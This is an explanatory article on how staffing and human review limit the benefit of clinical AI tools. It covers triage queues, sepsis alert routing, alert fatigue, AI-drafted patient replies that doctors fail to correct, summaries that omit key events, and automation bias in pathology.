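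Many radiology departments already use priority ordering, in which software checks each new scan for an urgent condition and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. In the 2023 model by Thompson and colleagues, a single radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan and one patient in ten has the condition. The software finds 95% of those patients and wrongly flags 11% of the others. When the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, the software saves affected patients about 2 minutes each. At 80%, the paper's text reports a saving of about an hour, but its summary plot shows roughly 36 minutes for nearly identical conditions. The smaller figure is more plausible because the queue formula gives an average wait of only 40 minutes without the software, and reordering can't save more time than patients were waiting.

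The threshold for flagging scans also affects how much time the software saves. If the software flags no scans or all of them, the radiologist reads them in order of arrival. The saving is greatest somewhere in between, and if the software flags more scans than that, false alerts increasingly delay the patients who need attention.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions with data from 11,252 chest scans at one academic hospital. The software looked for blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with clots fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7, a saving of 22.2 minutes compared with the 29.6 the model had predicted. At nights, weekends and holidays, the saving was 2.8 minutes compared with a predicted 2.1, though chance could easily explain the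 observed saving.

Workload explains the difference. If three radiologists were on duty, the arrival and reading times measured in the study imply a utilisation of about 95% in working hours and 64% at other times. A fourth radiologist would reduce the working-hours figure to about 71%, and the model predicts that the software would then save almost no time. A department that can hire another radiologist may therefore not need the software, at least for speed. Workload could also explain why some earlier studies of similar products found large time savings and others found none.

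The agreement between model and data is weaker evidence than it appears. The hospital's records did not show how many radiologists were available. Those involved in the study said there were typically three or four, and the prediction matches the working-hours result only if there were three. The study also compared two periods without randomising patients, and the period with the software largely coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic. Even so, it is useful that one model, with the same staffing assumption, predicted both a clear saving at busy times and almost none at quiet ones.

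Patients whose condition the software is not designed to detect may wait longer. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated a radiologist reading brain scans at 80% utilisation. One program flagged blocked arteries, and nothing flagged subdural bleeding, a type of bleeding around the brain. Patients with blocked arteries saved the most time when the program wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage, but those with subdural bleeding then waited up to 15 minutes longer than before. When the program flagged more scans, patients with blocked arteries saved less time and the delay for those with subdural bleeding grew to about 50 minutes. Adding a program for subdural bleeding helped those patients, but patients with another kind of bleeding, which neither program was designed to detect,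 then faced significant delays. The researchers had no clinical data to test these results, but a hospital can check for such delays by measuring waits for every urgent condition in the queue, including those its software is not designed to detect.

### Scans, appointments and beds

After a reviewer confirms an alert, the patient may need a scan, a clinic appointment or a bed, and each has its own queue. Executives from three US health systems described this problem at a conference panel in April 2026, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care warned against scanning every patient for a disease without enough appointments to treat those found to have it. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist at Penn Medicine, gave the example of software that detects possible heart disease from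 a heart tracing or CT scan. The patient then needs an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), followed by an appointment to act on the result. He also doubted that human review could remain the main safeguard, partly because "there are not enough humans".

The same arithmetic applies to each of these steps. Suppose a clinic can do 40 echocardiograms a week and ordinary referrals fill 36 of them. New software flags 40 heart tracings a week, and a cardiologist reviews them all promptly and sends 8 of the patients for echocardiograms. The clinic now receives 44 requests a week, four more than it can handle. After six months, 104 people are waiting, and a new patient waits more than two and a half weeks. The delay affects ordinary referrals as much as the patients the software found, and a hospital that measured only the cardiologist's response time would miss it.

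Pfeffer said that before Stanford introduces software that analyses echocardiograms, for example, it estimates how many more cardiologists it would need. "Let's do the calculation before we roll something out and create chaos," he told the panel. He argued that if the tool is valuable enough, the hospital should first expand the services that will receive the patients it flags. A shortage of beds sometimes has a cheaper solution. In the intensive care example by Singh and colleagues, the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the benefit lost to the shortage, but each false alert does more harm because it may take a bed from a surgical patient.

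A search through old records can produce a large number of findings all at once. Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health told the panel that its staff had built software to look for possible neurological conditions in the past year's MRI scans, and that the team was too small for the number of findings. The executives gave no figures, but if such a search found 500 people who needed an appointment and the clinic had ten spare appointments a week, the last of them would wait almost a year. The hospital would do better to search everything at once, have a specialist rank the findings by urgency, and arrange extra clinics before calling patients back. If it searched in monthly batches instead, starting with the most recent scans, many of the patients would wait just as long without knowing that anything might be wrong.

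## Deciding who receives an alert: hospital early-warning systems

Once a hospital knows how many alerts its staff can handle, it has to decide who gets them. Early-warning systems scan patients' records for signs of sepsis or of deterioration, meaning a decline serious enough to lead to intensive care or death. Some hospitals send alerts straight to the nurse or doctor looking after the patient. Others ask a clinician to open each alert and record whether they agree with it, or have a separate team of nurses screen the alerts and call the ward. Under every arrangement, somebody has to look at the false alerts, and each extra person between the software and the patient adds delay.

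### Alerts sent straight to the bedside

Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hospitals used it to alert the staff treating the patient. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays they examined. The model also flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis, which implies that it flagged about 18% of all stays and that roughly one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The researchers calculated an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

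Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at the hospitals that most need a warning, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

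An alert also adds little if the doctor already suspects sepsis. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics has usually already considered infection. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's reported success in identifying high-risk patients was 87%, but it fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023.

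Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems. The second version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

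The table shows the second version's results at the setting where it catches 60% of cases. Clinicians count as having recognised sepsis once they order antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture.

| Health system | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | Median warning before clinicians recognised sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
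| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

A hospital can't copy another's threshold, because Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory at 37 to catch the same share of cases. There are many alerts per case partly because the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Silencing alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduces the total, but it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

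At Michigan, the published rates imply that the second version flagged about 19% of patients, close to the share the first version flagged there in the 2021 study. The second version caught nearly twice as large a share of the cases, but it did not give staff fewer alerts to read. The comparison is rough because the later study also covered people who only visited the emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured accuracy, not deaths, and they suggest that bedside nurses or team meetings could help sort true alerts from false ones.

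A bedside alert can go to a nurse instead of a doctor. Emergency department nurses receive the alerts from a sepsis model called COMPOSER and decide whether to tell a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* explains that the alerts go to nurses because they open patients' charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and never see an alert that appears only in an open chart. Nurses told a doctor about roughly 55% of alerts, and those patients were more likely to get timely antibiotics. Deaths also fell after the hospital introduced the system. But nurses probably reported the clearer cases, and a before-and-after comparison of deaths can't rule out other changes in care as the cause.

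### Asking a clinician to confirm each alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, alerts clinicians to possible sepsis with an icon in their patient list rather than a pop-up or pager message. Opening the icon shows which factors led to the alert. The clinician then records whether she believes the patient has sepsis. A nurse can look at the alert first and pass it on.

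Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 visits and stays at five hospitals and flagged 31,591 of them, or about 13 a day at each hospital. It flagged 82% of the patients whom researchers later identified as having sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 73% of alerts within three hours and on 89% overall. The response rate measures only whether clinicians answered, though many hospitals would be glad to have one that high.

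The published counts also allow an estimate of the clinicians' accuracy. Clinicians judged alerts on about 7,600 patients with sepsis and 20,700 without. They confirmed 71% of the alerts on patients with sepsis and about 25% of the others. Patients with sepsis accounted for 27% of the alerts they judged and about half of those they confirmed, but clinicians also dismissed roughly 2,200 alerts on patients with sepsis. Some of those dismissals may have been correct, because the question was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients may have developed it later.

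Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient was younger, lacked the usual symptoms or had a severe illness that could mask sepsis. An independent warning could be most useful for these patients, so confirmation can remove some of the software's most valuable alerts along with its false alarms.

Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%, after adjustment for recorded differences between the patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that restates the result, includes the caution that the clinicians' responses were not randomised.

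Patients with obvious sepsis are easier to diagnose and treat, and this alone could explain a lower death rate among patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly. Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 1,000 have sepsis that is hard to recognise. In the obvious group 10% die and in the other 20% die, whether or not anyone confirms the alert. Clinicians quickly confirm 800 alerts in the obvious group and 400 in the other. Of the 1,200 patients with a quick confirmation, 160 die, or 13.3%. Of the 800 without one, 140 die, or 17.5%. The death rate is more than four percentage points lower with quick confirmation, even though confirmation has no effect on survival in this example.

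Adjustment removes this kind of error only if the records capture the factors that caused it. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives another example, in which a patient waits more than three hours because the care team is small or overwhelmed, and that team might also be slow with everything else. Roy Adams, a co-author of the study, told Freethink the researchers tried to control for as many factors as possible. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result can't show how many would have died without TREWS.

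Some of the benefit is probably real. Among patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, the median time to antibiotics was 1.85 hours shorter when clinicians quickly confirmed the alert than when they dismissed it or didn't judge it in time. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in deaths. At that rate, 1.85 hours would account for a 7–8% reduction, less than half of the 18.7%. The calculation is crude because the hourly figure has similar problems, but it suggests that differences between the patients or their care teams explain much of the gap. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers also stood to earn money from licensing the system.

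*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial at one centre in Thailand that compared an AI sepsis alert with standard care. Among patients with sepsis, 68% of the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of the standard care group. The trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it does not show whether a nurse, a doctor or a separate team should receive the alert. Only three of the review's 11 studies measured any effect on real care.

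### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, hides the alerts from ward staff. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse working remotely reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and calls the physician, who can start urgent treatment, arrange palliative care or both. The remote nurse then follows the patient's record to check that staff complete the agreed steps.

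Clinicians at two pilot hospitals had seen the scores themselves, on a dashboard that the software updated every six hours. Kaiser changed this to limit alert fatigue. If the estimates are accurate, more than nine in ten patients who barely reach the threshold will not deteriorate in the next 12 hours, and ward staff who saw all those alerts might soon stop reading them.

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the program as Kaiser introduced it at the other 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. They compared stays in which a patient reached the threshold, 15,487 with the program running and 28,462 without it. Kaiser Permanente's *Real time in hospital alerts* gives raw 30-day death rates of 15.8% with the program and 20.4% without it, a relative difference of 23%. After the researchers adjusted for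 differences between the patients and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Fewer patients went to intensive care (17.7% compared with 20.9%, before adjustment).

The Kaiser comparison is stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison. A patient's group depended on her score and on whether her hospital had started the program, so a busy or inattentive team could not move her from one group to the other. But Kaiser chose the order of most of the hospitals for practical reasons, and the comparison group included patients from the year before the launch, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference. Kaiser also introduced new staff roles, training and palliative care procedures with the software. A hospital that bought a similar model without hiring the nurses would have no good reason to expect the same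 result.

The remote part of the program needs few people. *What do we do after the pilot is done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports about 16,000 alerts a year across the 21 hospitals, or 44 a day. At 12 minutes each, the first chart reviews would take less than nine hours a day for the whole system, though following the patients afterwards adds to this. The hospitals need many more staff, because each keeps a rapid-response nurse with no regular patients on duty day and night. Filling that post at all 21 hospitals takes 3,528 hours a week, or about 88 full-time nurses before holidays and sickness. Some hospitals employ these nurses anyway, so adding the program costs them much less.

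Kaiser's threshold keeps the workload low but misses about half of the patients who deteriorate, so ward staff still have to notice those patients and call for help. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues that a hospital shouldn't depend on bedside staff alone to raise the alarm either, because deterioration on general wards often goes unnoticed for long periods. A remote team works best as a second way to get patients help, and it becomes dangerous if ward staff start to take the team's silence as a sign that a patient is stable.

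The 12-hour warning also leaves time for two nurses to screen an alert before it reaches the doctor. If they take half an hour, most of the warning remains. At Emory, where Epic's model typically gave 1.4 hours of warning before clinicians recognised sepsis, the same half hour would use up more than a third of that time. In a quarter of the cases the model caught there, the warning came no more than 36 minutes ahead, so screening would leave at most six minutes.

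### Phoning emergency doctors at Duke

Duke University Hospital uses a system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department, where time is short. Every hour, the system estimates the chance that a patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. Nurses rather than doctors monitor the patients in a web application, and they phone the emergency physician about those at risk. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that more than 20% of adults admitted through the department develop sepsis by this definition, so a call there is more likely to concern a real case than one at a hospital where sepsis is rare.

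*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke introduced the system. During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and 7 were at high risk, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. If the two groups didn't overlap and each patient took 12 minutes, a nurse would spend a little over four hours a day on them.

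Four hours is likely to be an underestimate, because "the nurse phones the doctor" leaves out much of the work. The nurse has to choose a moment when a doctor with a dozen or more patients can talk. She must know the chart well enough to answer questions about a patient she may never have seen, and explain a score she did not produce. If the doctor disagrees, the nurse has to decide whether to press the point with someone who has more authority, and if nothing happens she has to call again. If a hospital plans only for the minutes spent reading charts, its nurses will probably have to do the rest in time meant for other patients.

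Kaiser's design avoids some of this. Its remote nurse calls another nurse, who sees the patient before contacting the physician. Kaiser also made follow-up a formal part of the remote nurse's job.

There is little evidence that Sepsis Watch improved care. The same review reports that the system improved compliance with treatment standards, but the percentages it quotes, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, are from before the launch.

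### Justified dismissal and alert fatigue

Drug alerts, which warn prescribers that two medicines may interact, have a longer record of dismissals than sepsis alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital dismissed (researchers usually say "overrode") 92% of 7,098 such alerts. The article lists dismissal rates of 58%, 88% and 95% from early studies and 91%, 94% and 96% from recent ones, so two decades of work on these systems have not made dismissal less common.

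A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that staff are tired of alerts, because if only 12% of alerts are true, a perfect reviewer would dismiss the other 88%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) therefore reviews both how often doctors override alerts and whether they are right to. A dismissal is justified if the reviewer has checked the alert and correctly concluded that nothing more needs doing, either because the alert is false or because she is already treating the problem. Alert fatigue means that she responds less because of earlier alerts, regardless of whether the current one needs action.

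The health system where staff acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts is an example of why the overall rate is misleading. If acknowledging an alert means opening it, staff probably left most of these alerts unread. The 13% is close to the share of flagged patients who had sepsis in the 2021 study, but staff couldn't have acknowledged only the true alerts without also looking at the false ones.

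Dismissing an alert can also be sensible when it comes at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described opening a chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority at that moment. Showing the prompt later would help more than removing it. Other staff in the same study felt no fatigue because their system's alerts were so poor that they didn't rely on them. A survey could therefore find little alert fatigue in a hospital where staff disregard the alerts.

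In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two ways alert fatigue might arise. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much work or too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. They may also become desensitised, responding less to the same alert after seeing it repeatedly. Sending alerts to someone with fewer other duties should help with overload, but a nurse dedicated to handling alerts could become as desensitised as anyone else, so addressing desensitisation calls for fewer repeated alerts.

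The TREWS data fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians were less likely to judge an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. They were also more likely to dismiss true alerts in the evening and at night, even after the researchers allowed for the patients' symptoms, which is hard to explain as justified dismissal. But clinicians who had recently dealt with an alert were 22% more likely to judge the next one within three hours, and less likely to dismiss a true one. Practice may have helped them, or they may have been clinicians who liked the system.

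Evidence from nurses supports this, though it is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, cites a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports, and wards with more alerts may differ in other ways. Of 48 studies of vital-sign monitors covered by *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found mainly negative effects from alerts and 14 found positive ones. Some staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

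A hospital can test whether staff dismiss true alerts because of workload or lack of knowledge by asking a specialist to judge a sample of dismissed alerts from quiet and busy shifts, without telling her which shift each came from. If staff dismiss 10% of true alerts on quiet shifts and 30% on busy ones, workload is the likely cause, and sending the alerts to someone else may help. If they dismiss 30% on both, they may lack the knowledge to recognise the cases, and a new recipient will do better only if she has that knowledge.

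### Large and small hospitals

None of these studies compared different ways of assigning alerts, so a hospital has to choose partly based on its size, its existing staff and how much warning the software gives.

The case for a dedicated team to screen alerts from general wards is strongest at a large hospital. At Kaiser's rate of one new alert a day for every 35 patients, a hospital with 500 inpatients would receive about 14 a day. The first reviews would take less than three hours a day, too little to justify a nurse who does nothing else, but large hospitals often have rapid-response nurses who could screen the alerts between calls. These nurses would also see enough alerts to stay in practice. In the emergency department, asking the treating doctor or nurse to confirm each alert is probably better, because sepsis moves quickly and the person who can act is already there. Emergency staff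 also responded best to TREWS. Sending unscreened alerts to bedside staff makes most sense for a large hospital when the alerts are accurate, or when the first step takes as little effort as repeating a set of observations.

At the same rate, a small hospital with 70 inpatients would receive about two alerts a day. Filling a screening post around the clock would take more than four full-time nurses, for a total of 24 minutes of chart review a day. Sending the alerts to the bedside nurse, who decides whether to call the doctor, costs almost nothing extra, and two alerts a day spread over several nurses are unlikely to tire anyone. But each nurse may see only one every few weeks and get little practice. Confirmation by a doctor doesn't require a teaching hospital, since *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes TREWS in use across a 285-bed community hospital. Where one doctor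 covers the whole building at night, however, her confirmation may take a long time, and the nurse should be free to start examining the patient and taking blood tests without it.

Small hospitals could also share a remote team, as Kaiser's do. This is easier for Kaiser, which owns its hospitals and runs them on one records system. Independent hospitals would first have to agree on access to records and on who is responsible for a missed call. Sharing also solves only the screening problem. A remote nurse can read the chart of a patient a hundred miles away, but on every shift she needs the name and phone number of someone who can reach the bed.

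## Reviewing drafts and recommendations in large numbers

Busy staff tend to dismiss too many alerts and approve too many drafts and recommendations, because those are the easiest responses. A nurse can close a sepsis alert unread with one click, which leaves the patient's care unchanged. Approving a draft reply unread also takes one click, but it sends the reply to the patient. To disagree with the draft, the doctor has to find the fault, work out what the reply should have said and type it.

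Overload is also harder to see with drafts than with alerts. Suppose a doctor has two hours a day for messages and a careful review takes three minutes, so she can check 40 drafts. If 100 alerts arrived and each took three minutes, 60 would still be waiting at the end of the day, and somebody would probably notice. With 100 drafts, she can clear the inbox by spending 72 seconds on each. Seeing no backlog, the hospital may conclude that it has enough reviewers.

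An omission in a draft can be harder to spot than a wrong statement. For example, a patient who takes a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee. The drafted advice is to take it with food and not to exceed the dose on the packet. Both instructions are reasonable, but the draft doesn't mention that ibuprofen and blood thinners together can cause serious bleeding. A doctor can spot a wrong dose by reading the draft, but to spot this omission she has to remember that he takes a blood thinner or open the medication list.

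### Faulty replies that doctors sent

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch such errors. According to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the doctors failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

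The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). These figures imply that roughly a quarter of the time, a doctor edited a faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that someone checked the medical content. The doctors' opinions were no better a guide, since 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

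Doctors might take more care with their own patients than in a simulation. But more than a fifth of these drafts were faulty, and if errors are much rarer in practice, doctors will have less reason to expect one and may miss a larger share. The study had no group of doctors writing replies unaided, who would also have made some mistakes, so it can't show whether review met the human-alone standard. Still, it shows that approval by a qualified doctor is weak evidence that a draft is correct.

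### Time saved after reading and editing

TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU researchers found drafts cut clinicians' response time by about 20 seconds. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply normally takes nearly five minutes, and a doctor who answers 30 messages a day would save ten minutes. The researchers warned that reviewing and editing drafts could offset the gain in the long run. Time saved is also an ambiguous measure, because the doctor who saves the most may be sending drafts unread.

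A larger study, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), was less favourable. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at a rural health system, using a tool they built to compare AI drafts with real replies. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and that they often created more editing work than they saved. The conclusion about editing appears to rest on differences in wording, not on timed work. A doctor may be happy to send a reply she would have written differently, so the comparison could overstate the editing. But a missing follow-up question is a real fault, and a doctor who is skimming will easily overlook it.

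AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have a similarly mixed record. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors, one scribe cut documentation time by 9.5% and another made no significant difference.

Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that such measurements leave out part of the work. The doctor usually checks the note from memory after the consultation, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. If the note turns "we might consider a scan" into a plan for a scan, a booking clerk or another doctor who wasn't in the room may have to sort it out. The article does not measure how often this happens. A hospital could find out by counting the queries that other staff raise about notes before and after it introduces a scribe.

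### Workload with drafts and with alerts

In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals. Most of the studies used some version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding their work is. Drafting tools generally lowered these ratings. When they pooled two studies of AI scribes, clinicians' ratings of effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations, a very large change, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.16.

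Results for alerts and other decision support were mixed. A sepsis alert in a children's emergency department raised average workload from 43 to 57 points out of 100. Software that marked suspicious areas on prostate scans did not significantly change radiologists' workload, although average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. But a tool that guided staff through massive blood transfusions lowered workload from 64.5 to 57.1 in a simulation. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool them.

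The contrast probably arises because a scribe takes over a job the doctor already had, while an alert adds one. The evidence is limited, however. Gong and colleagues have moderate certainty that scribes reduce workload overall, but for individual outcomes their certainty is moderate for effort, low for time pressure and very low for mental demand. Their certainty is also very low for alerts, other decision support and imaging software. Most of the clinicians who tried scribes had volunteered, and few studies followed them for more than three months. The odds of burnout also roughly halved in the pooled studies, but the prediction interval was so wide that burnout could plausibly rise at a new hospital.

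Only one study in the review examined AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctors' average task load fell from 61.3 to 47.3 points over five weeks. The study had no control group, and 30% of the doctors did not answer the follow-up survey.

None of the 21 studies measured the effort of checking the AI's output, so lower workload could mean that the software had taken over the typing, that clinicians were checking less than they should, or both. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, but the group missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. A hospital can reasonably use workload surveys to judge whether staff like a drafting tool, but not whether they are reviewing its drafts properly.

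### Omissions and missing source information

Omissions are common in AI-written summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten doctors on AI summaries of patients' records. The comments were positive overall, but when the doctors found a summary inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. The true number of omissions is probably higher, because doctors could report only the ones they noticed.

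A summary can also be accurate line by line but omit the most important events. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, found a median score of 5 out of 5 for correctness in every department. Yet 20 of the AI summaries, or 6.8%, scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of those 20 left out the clinical course (what had happened to the patient in hospital), and nearly half left out the plan for managing the patient's condition.

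A doctor who has the full record can find such gaps if she has time to compare the two documents. She may be unable to find them if the missing information was never in the record. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) show how this could happen with a hypothetical example about discharging newborn babies from intensive care, which they built from two real accounts. By "oversight asymmetry" they mean that someone has the duty to check an output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it. They analysed 64 Reddit discussions and did not observe anyone using AI to write neonatal discharge documents.

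In the first account, a doctor proposed removing a baby's feeding tube, and the nurses successfully argued for keeping it one more day. In the second, a rehabilitation clinician received an AI-written discharge summary that listed a dose of an anticonvulsant, a drug for preventing seizures. The summary gave no reason for the dose and did not mention whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The clinician noticed the gap because a drug with no stated reason looks odd.

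Suppose software writes the baby's discharge summary from notes that don't record why the nurses were worried about feeding. The summary lists weight, feeds and medicines correctly. The doctor who signs it can read every line, compare it with the whole record and find nothing wrong. To discover what is missing, she would have to talk to the nurses or the parents, and nothing in the document gives her a reason to. More reviewing time would not help unless she used it to talk to them.

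In another discussion, doctors praised a tool that linked each statement in a summary to the note it came from. One doctor, who always read the summary and added what was missing, estimated that the tool had at least halved the time spent. The links make it quicker to check what a summary contains, but they don't show what it omits.

There is some evidence that AI summaries omit less than human ones. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and clinician-written summaries for 401 babies at a neonatal unit in India. The AI summaries scored 0.91 out of 1 for completeness, and the clinicians' scored 0.67. If that is right, a reviewer who starts from an AI draft may let fewer omissions through than one who starts from a blank page. But the same language model wrote the AI summaries and graded both sets. The researchers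 had also revised the model's instructions over 15 rounds using feedback about omissions, while the clinicians received no such feedback. The model graded each summary against the written record, so it could not have detected the missing feeding concern in the hypothetical case.

### Time pressure and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested whether hurried experts follow wrong advice more often. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum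 needed for a common genetic test.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. Time pressure from a countdown did not change this rate, with 19 such cases out of 280 in each condition, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI's estimates in general. The wrong answers in these cases averaged 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though with only 19 cases in each condition, chance could easily explain the difference.

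The AI made the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but it did not help them judge more often correctly whether a sample fell above or below 25%, the threshold that determines whether it is suitable for the test. The experts followed the AI into an error in 38 cases and to a correction in 29. A hospital that tracked only the average error would have recorded an improvement, even though the experts would have misclassified slightly more patients' samples.

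The 7% figure may also be too high. Pathologists' estimates vary, and some of these experts would probably have gone from a correct estimate to an incorrect one on a second attempt without any AI. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it can't separate that variation from automation bias. The researchers also acknowledge that the countdown was an imperfect substitute for a busy day, because pathologists normally face a pile of specimens rather than a timer on each one. A person who has ten seconds for one image may respond differently from someone who has 200 images to finish before going home.

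Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure, and more experienced experts relied on its number less. This influence is difficult to detect from approvals and rejections, because an expert can reject the AI's exact figure and still move most of the way towards it.

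### Refusing claims in batches

In the best-known example of rapid review, the news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the treatment necessary. If it wasn't, a doctor could sign the refusal along with many others, without opening the patient's file.

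At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 29 doctors over the two months. An insurer that signs in batches saves a lot of money on reviewers, whether or not the refusals are correct.

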